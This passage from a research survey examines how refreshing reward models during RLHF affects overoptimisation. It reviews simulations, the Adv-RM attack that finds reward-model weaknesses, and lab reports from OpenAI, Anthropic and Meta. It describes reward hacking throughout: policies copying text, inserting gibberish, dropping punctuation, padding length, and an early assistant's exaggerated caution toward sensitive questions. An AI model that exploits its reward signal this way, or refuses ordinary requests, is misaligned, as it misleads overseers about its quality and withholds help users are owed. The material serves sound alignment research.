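Refreshing therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. In the example, a policy that reaches a KL of 400 ends with a gold reward of 0.02 with one reward model, but would end with 5.56 with four rounds.

With k rounds, the gold reward also peaks k times as high, at k² times the KL. Four rounds would move the peak from 1.48 at a KL of 55 to 5.91 at a KL of 874, after which the gold reward would fall as before. In this model, refreshing postpones overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it. Refreshing also doesn't change the noise error in α, however many rounds there are.

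The formula can't hold for very short rounds, because it would imply unlimited gains from refreshing often enough. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down below some minimum distance. The predicted gains also depend on each round ending before it produces a net loss. In the example, a single round that covers a distance of 25 loses 1.09 points, and four such rounds would lose about 4.4.

### Four rounds with a small language model

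Wolf and colleagues ran the repeated refreshes with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of the four rounds, they collected comparisons of replies to 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty. They scored the policies on 2,000 other instructions and ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

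In the first round, the policy's gold score turned negative once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high KL, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy each time gave the best results. Pooling helped most at KLs between 50 and 200. Reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did somewhat worse.

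Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models and combining them, either by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging was no better than using the newest model alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest nearly matched pooling the data.

The improvement flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger the more two distributions differ. In each of the four rounds, the discrepancy fell while the policy was approaching the kind of output that the comparisons covered, then rose as the policy moved further away. The rise was fastest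 in the first round.

The comparison with fooling images predicts this pattern. But each refresh made the problem smaller, which the fifteen rounds of retraining on digits never did.

### More comparisons or fresher ones?

By the fourth round, pooling had given the reward model both newer outputs and four times as many comparisons to learn from. The extra data alone should have helped. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Wolf and colleagues' first reward model had only 1,000. The two groups used different models, so the threshold may not carry over, but the collapse in the first round may partly reflect a reward model that had hardly learned anything.

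The amount of data could also explain why the gains flattened. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 replies per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model reached. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well, but growth is slow under either formula.

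They also prove an upper limit of the same form for a simplified model in which each reply's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and a policy can't do better on average than choosing the best reply it has information about. The highest of N such draws is about √(2 · log N) standard deviations above the mean, so each doubling of the data raises the limit by less than the one before.

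In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, pooling raised M from 1,000 to 4,000, so √(log M) rose by 0.13 in the second round, 0.07 in the third and 0.05 in the fourth. Gains would therefore have shrunk even if new outputs were no more useful than old ones. Aouad and colleagues took all their comparisons from a single fixed policy and leave data collected during training to later work, so their formula may not describe refreshing exactly.

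Newer outputs seem to help even without more data. The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, although its reward model had no more data in the fourth round than in the first. But the experiment had no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's replies, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of pooling comes from refreshing and how much from having more labels.

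### Why carried-over policies recover badly

Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when they continued training from the latest policy. These policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved every round, even though their reward models learned from the same kind of sample of old and new comparisons.

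Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety. Long training against a reward model makes a policy's outputs more alike, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a better kind of output only if the policy sometimes produces it. Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's replies avoids a bad habit. Wolf and colleagues' training program collected replies in batches of 256, so about one batch in forty would contain such a reply. Even with a perfectly accurate new reward model, training would then have almost no replies without the habit to reinforce.

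The comparisons also become less informative when most replies share a fault. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the combined effect, in which reward model errors build up and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied replies.

As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round from a weighted average of the policy's weights at the beginning and end of the previous round. On average these policies improved steadily, and they did better with the larger reward models. But the runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover.

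These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues' prediction, although that prediction assumes the policy carries over from one round to the next. Each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds went well past the peak, where the formula also predicts losses. Stopping each round at its peak might have worked much better.

### Would the rounds settle down?

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues connect refreshing to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later judged on. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs leaves it unchanged. Such a model would be as accurate as possible on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

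A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable model under three conditions. Two concern the shape of the training error. The third, which reinforcement learning generally violates, is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

For example, suppose a policy can give two answers, equally likely at the start, and the reward model scores them 1.00 and 0.99. With no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the first answer. If a refresh lowers the first score by 0.02, the best policy always gives the second. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 52.5% of the time before the refresh and 47.5% afterwards. A strong penalty therefore makes the third condition easier to meet, but the coefficient Wolf and colleagues used, 0.0001, has almost no such effect. Since the theorem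 doesn't apply here, refreshing might eventually stop changing the reward model, but there is no guarantee that it will.

### Searching for a reward model's faults on purpose

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's faults came to light only as the policy happened to exploit them. Adv-RM, the attack by Bukharin and colleagues that exploits disagreement between two reward models, looks for them deliberately. The attacking policy receives

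R₁ − λ · R₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ minus a large constant if it isn't

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second one, and λ is about 10. The threshold is the average R₁ of the starting model's replies to the same prompt. In tests with a gold model, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with the full formula, 16% of the time when λ was 1, and never when the researchers removed the threshold.

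They attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test. An attack succeeds if the reward model scores the attacking reply higher than an ordinary one but the judge prefers the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Example of what it overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Replies that repeat the prompt |
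| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Replies without punctuation |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 80%. The human judgements support this for two of the models, but the rate for the third falls just short. The low figure of 24% may reflect a failure of the judge more than of the attack, since Bukharin and colleagues point out that the replies can also fool language models acting as judges. Each reward model had its own weaknesses, and attacks made for one seldom worked on another.

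The researchers didn't retrain these three models. The reward models that withstood the attack after two rounds of retraining were the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter models. In each pair added to the training data, the preferred answer was an ordinary reply with an above-average score.

Ordinary policies trained against the retrained models improved on the starting policy, as judged by other models, for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional reward model. In the version with a gold model, the highest gold reward was only slightly better than before, and the main benefit was that the reward stayed high afterwards. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would have given little sign of the improvement.

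Adding more than about 1,000 attacking replies made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the replies are too similar. The full procedure also took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

The attack's failure after two rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean only that the two reward models now share their errors. Bukharin and colleagues tried word substitutions and changes of writing style on the original models, but they report no other deliberate attack on the retrained ones. Ordinary policy training does provide a second kind of search, since it optimizes only for high scores and doesn't depend on disagreement between the models. With the retrained models, it also took longer to go wrong.

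### What the image and language experiments measured

These results are much more encouraging than the fifteen rounds on digits, but part of the difference lies in what each group measured.

| Experiment | Search after retraining | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, digits and photographs | The same CPPN search, started again | Median confidence in the best picture found for each class |
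| Wolf and colleagues | A policy trained from the original model | Average gold score of its replies to 2,000 instructions |
| Bukharin and colleagues, attack | A new attacking policy | Share of prompts on which the attack succeeds |
| Bukharin and colleagues, policy training | An ordinary policy | Judges' scores or gold reward during training |

The image experiments recorded the best result of each search, so one fooling image per digit was enough to count against the classifier, whereas an average gold score can stay high while some replies exploit the reward model. If 98% of a policy's replies improve by 1 point and the other 2% are nonsense that scores −5, the average still rises by 0.88. Wolf and colleagues' results therefore show that refreshing reduced exploitation that spoils a large share of replies, but not how hard it would be to find a single bad reply that the fourth reward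 model scores highly.

The attack rate in Adv-RM is closer to the measure used in the image experiments, and its fall resembles the ImageNet result, where one retraining made the original search much less successful. Both studies repeated the search that had supplied the training examples. Adv-RM has the advantage of the second test with ordinary policies, whereas Nguyen and colleagues never tried another kind of search on the retrained ImageNet classifier.

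Running the Adv-RM attack on each of Wolf and colleagues' four reward models would provide both kinds of measure for the same models. If the average gold score improved from round to round while the attack kept succeeding, the language results would look much more like the digit results.

### Refreshing without new labels

Labelling is the expensive part of a refresh, so some researchers have tried to adapt the reward model using only the comparisons they already have. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

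w = [π(y₀|x) · π(y₁|x)] / [π₀(y₀|x) · π₀(y₁|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the replies. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one reply and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times.

They argue that a reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere has to be less accurate somewhere. Ordinary training makes it accurate on the original policy's replies, and even unlimited comparisons of those replies wouldn't make it the best possible model for a later policy. The weights shift the accuracy to the current policy's replies.

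The main test used summaries of forum posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and about 278,000 comparisons. Ordinary RLHF with a 1-billion-parameter policy produced summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summary 62.9% of the time. One retraining raised this to 71.4% and a second to 73.6%. Other policies and a chatbot task also showed gains, though some were small.

The reweighting probably accounts for less than half of this. Real weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues shrink them by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a million times as likely to write then counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. Their method also resets the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each stage, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a single-seed test, resetting the reference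 point alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model.

The experiment still shows that policies carried over from stage to stage can keep improving, which Wolf and colleagues' policies did not. The policies here trained under a much stronger KL penalty and against a reward model with far more data, so they had probably picked up fewer faults before each retraining. Continuing from the latest policy may be safe as long as it hasn't already overoptimised.

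If the policy starts using a trick that appears in none of the old comparisons, reweighting them can't train the reward model to penalize it. The equivalent in the image experiments would be to retrain a classifier on a different mixture of its old fooling images. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests a related idea, adapting the reward model to the latest policy's replies during training. It reports that policies improved faster on the true reward, in experiments with three seeds.

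### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) refreshes the reward model most often, after every step of policy training. The training problems are mathematics questions with known answers, so a program can check the replies. The reward model takes the correct answer and the policy's reply as input and estimates whether the reply is right.

When the checking program accepts a reply, the reply is correct 96% of the time, but the program accepts only 63% of correct replies because it can't read answers in unusual formats. Hong and colleagues therefore use it only to find correct examples. For each problem, they take one of the policy's replies that the program accepts, have a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, and train the reward model to score the original above the rewrite.

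The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Checking program alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.02% | 42.69% |

With the frozen reward model, Qwen's accuracy on one of the problem sets collapsed around step 120, just as the reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Ibarz and colleagues found the same contrast in Atari games. The difference here is larger than most of the effects in the other language experiments.

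It is less clear how the updates prevent the collapse. Hong and colleagues say that the updates remove opportunities for exploitation as the policy changes. But the wrong answers in the training data are made by rewriting correct ones, so the bad examples never include replies that fool the reward model. The updates might work by raising the scores of correct replies in the policy's current style, or by changing the reward model too often for any one trick to work for long. The reward model's accuracy on a standard set of test replies stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from better scoring of ordinary replies.

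The labels in this experiment are also unusually good. Training on the checking program alone, with no reward model, came within about half a percentage point of the full method, but most uses of RLHF have no such program. Hong and colleagues did not freeze the final reward model and train a new policy against it, the test that exposed loopholes in three of the Atari games.

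## Reports from laboratories that refresh reward models with human labels

Human labellers, unlike a gold model, miss errors, take shortcuts and disagree with one another. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published detailed accounts of refreshing reward models with human labels. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested newer comparisons against older ones, keeping the number of labels the same.

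### Nineteen retrainings in one run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. The tasks were to continue a passage from a book cheerfully, to continue one with vivid description, to summarise Reddit posts, and to summarise news articles. For each prompt, people picked the best of four outputs.

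In the online version, people labelled the current policy's outputs throughout its training run. The researchers trained a reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far. Labelling was fastest at the start, and three-quarters of the labels planned for the run were due by its halfway point. In the offline version, people labelled only the original model's outputs, and the reward model never changed.

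| Task | Labels in each version | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Refreshing helped with summaries but made no clear difference to the book passages. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need very little data. They also held the KL divergence from the original model to 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for description, so these policies may have stayed close enough to it for the first labels to remain useful.

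The advantage for summaries is less certain than it appears in the table. Training several policies per setting with human labellers was expensive, and results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. The paper's introduction also gives the online policy's win rate on Reddit posts as 71%, not 64%.

### The summariser that learned to copy

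Labellers preferred the online policies' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. These scores were suspiciously high, and the researchers found that the policies were mostly copying. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained policies on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

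Copying helps with accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each policy and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only statements that the text supported. For the original model, the figure was six out of 30 on each task. The researchers told labellers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying. However, the researchers don't think this explains why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspect that some labellers mainly looked for copied text because that was a quick way to check accuracy.

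More labels of the same kind couldn't correct this, because the labellers saw the copied summaries and chose them. The reward model was correctly learning a flawed preference. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the labeller could mark down an exploit once it appeared in the clips.

Collecting labels continuously made careless work harder to catch in time, because the reward model might already have trained on some of a worker's labels before the labelling company identified the problem. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, freezing the reward model while the policy trains and collecting new labels afterwards.

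### Weekly refreshes at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which gave them a reason to refresh the models. Overall, their reward model for helpfulness predicted people's choices well. When it scored one reply a point above another, people chose that reply close to 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. But accuracy fell when both replies had high scores. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. The training data also contained few such replies, a shortage that new comparisons could fix.

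A second experiment showed that policies could exploit the weakness. The researchers divided their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and then trained a policy against the first model. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores increasingly exceeded the second's. Larger reward models were more robust. Like Bukharin and colleagues' attack, the test couldn't detect errors the two models shared.

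Bai and colleagues then refreshed their reward models and policies about once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to all the earlier ones in the training data. They trained a new policy each time instead of continuing with the last one, which was also the more reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. To keep the replies varied, they had crowdworkers talk to several policies from different stages of training. They relied very little on the KL penalty, which usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence was usually below 100.

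Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed policies to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. One reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of replies by the original model. The other learned from the same number, divided equally among three sources:

- the original model's replies
- replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
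- replies by the weekly policies

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, which shows that newer human comparisons can be more useful than the same number of older ones. Wolf and colleagues' experiment did not include this test.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because only a third of the second set came from the weekly policies. The two policies also trained on different prompts, which came partly from each policy's own set of comparisons. The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of their work probably improved, so some of the benefit could come from better labels.

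Five weeks of refreshing produced a better policy, but the final reward model still overrated it. When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in its training, they found much smaller gains than the reward model had predicted. A significant part of this gap arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the training prompts, but the reward model also misjudged the replies themselves. This test is close to a fresh attack, since the policy was trained against the finished reward model and people then judged the result.

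The labels also had faults. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Refreshing the reward model weekly with these labels would train it to favour such links, much as Ziegler's labellers trained their reward model to favour copying.

The weekly rounds also covered only helpfulness. Earlier in the project, many policies had responded to almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Crowdworkers collecting the harmlessness data had tried to provoke the model and chosen the more harmful reply, so the comparisons trained the reward model on what to avoid but not on what a good answer looked like. The researchers partly solved this by using more helpfulness prompts in policy training, without collecting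 new harmlessness comparisons.

### Fourteen batches at Meta

Meta used far more labels for its chatbot Llama 2-Chat, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches that grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts writing replies unlike those in the training data. Meta therefore collected comparisons of replies from the latest policies before each new round of policy training. The policy had five main versions, so new labels arrived more often than new versions did.

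Meta took the two replies in each comparison from different versions of the model, including the new version and the previous one, partly to check that the new one hadn't become worse. These pairs should also make the new version's faults easier to correct.

Meta's reward models became more accurate as each week's data arrived, and accuracy was still rising at the end. But each week made the training set larger as well as newer, and Meta doesn't report results for a reward model trained on an equal number of old comparisons. The improvement could therefore come mostly from having more data.

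Accuracy depended heavily on how different the two replies were. The table shows how often each final reward model agreed with people on its own test set, grouped by how strongly those people preferred one reply.

| People's preference | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
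| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

As the policies improved, a growing share of comparisons were near-ties, in which the two replies were about equally good. This can lower a reward model's average accuracy even if the model hasn't become worse. For example, if a model is right on 80.7% of clear differences and 54.7% of near-ties, its accuracy falls from 75.5% to 67.7% when near-ties go from 20% of the comparisons to 50%. Similarly, Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74% of the comparisons from the original model but only 67% of those from the weekly policies. Accuracy on the newest comparisons is therefore a poor measure of whether refreshing works, unless researchers allow for how close the replies are.

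Meta also looked for overoptimisation by scoring its policies with another reward model, trained on a variety of public comparisons. The scores had not diverged, and *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. This remains a guess because there was no policy trained against a reward model that was never refreshed for comparison. Meta was also cautious when it used reinforcement learning. It applied a KL penalty five to ten times as strong as Anthropic's, ran only 200 to 400 training steps and chose when to stop by checking results on separate prompts. Such short training might not have caused overoptimisation even with an older reward model.

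One setback came from the policy's training data rather than the reward model. Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy by sampling several replies to each prompt and imitating the one with the highest score. The third version learned only from the second version's replies, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best replies from all earlier versions. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

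### Updates during training in newer models

The Chinese developer MiniMax updates its reward model when it detects a problem, not on a fixed schedule. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reward model that is a language model and compares each reply with a reference answer. This reward model preferred longer replies even when a shorter one was better. The developers first tried to correct this bias before policy training, using more varied data, changes to the reward model's design and adversarial examples that exposed its weaknesses. These measures often failed once the policy began to train against the reward model.

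They therefore monitor reply length during training and recalibrate the reward model immediately if replies get longer without better results or deeper reasoning. The failure of the earlier fixes is useful evidence because it resembles what happened to classifiers that trained on old fooling images and then faced a new search. But the report doesn't give the number of recalibrations or compare the results with a run without any. Monitoring length also can't reveal a trick that leaves length unchanged.

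A small experiment supports updating reward models during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public conversation data. The reward came from a classifier that used eight features of a reply to distinguish the policy's replies from examples to imitate. With a frozen classifier, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Updating the classifier during training suppressed this growth, but the effect on quality depended on which features the classifier used. No one labelled new replies, so the experiment shows that updates can stop a known exploit but provides little evidence about human feedback.

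Developers can also update a language model that acts as a critic by continuing to train it on the policy's latest attempts at problems that a program can mark. The critic uses written rules to compare replies to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, and developers hope that practice on the checkable problems will improve its judgement of these replies too. Hong and colleagues succeeded with updates at every step, but they trained and tested only on mathematics, so their result doesn't show whether the improvement carries over. The written rules can also mislead the critic. For instance, a rule against hedging may lead it to favour confident replies even when a question has no clear answer.

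*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month, eight of them after its public launch. It reports continued gains in user engagement, measured by giving different versions to different users. Engagement is measured independently of the reward model's score, but people may also spend more time with a model that flatters them. The gains reflect everything that changed between versions, so they can't show how much any reward model update contributed.

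These examples show that some developers update reward models or critics during training, but not how common the practice is or how often the makers of today's leading models do it.

### Why company results are hard to compare

Companies want a better product, so they usually change several things at once. Between Meta's first and last policies, the number of comparisons grew greatly, labellers moved from simple prompts to harder ones, and the training method changed. Anthropic's controlled comparison is valuable because it removes most of these differences, but it covers only one pair of policies.

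Outsiders can't easily find out what these reports leave out. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results aren't fully available. A company also has little reason to report a failed refresh, especially if it never released the resulting model. Outsiders know about the copying summariser and the worse poems because the researchers chose to describe them.

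It is also unclear how often to refresh a reward model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training and feedback with an agent that people asked to build towers, starting with 55,000 recorded attempts. It calls for more research on how much data to collect and how to alternate between training and feedback. Neither Anthropic nor Meta compared weekly updates with more or less frequent ones.

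Developers also seldom test how much more training the final reward model could withstand. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises checking a trained policy with independent tests as well as the reward model it trained on. Anthropic and Meta both did this with human judges. But a company normally stops training while its policy is still improving, so even a careful check of the released model may reveal little about the faults that longer training would exploit. The relearning test used in games is designed to find such faults. Neither company reports a version that continues training well past the usual stopping point.
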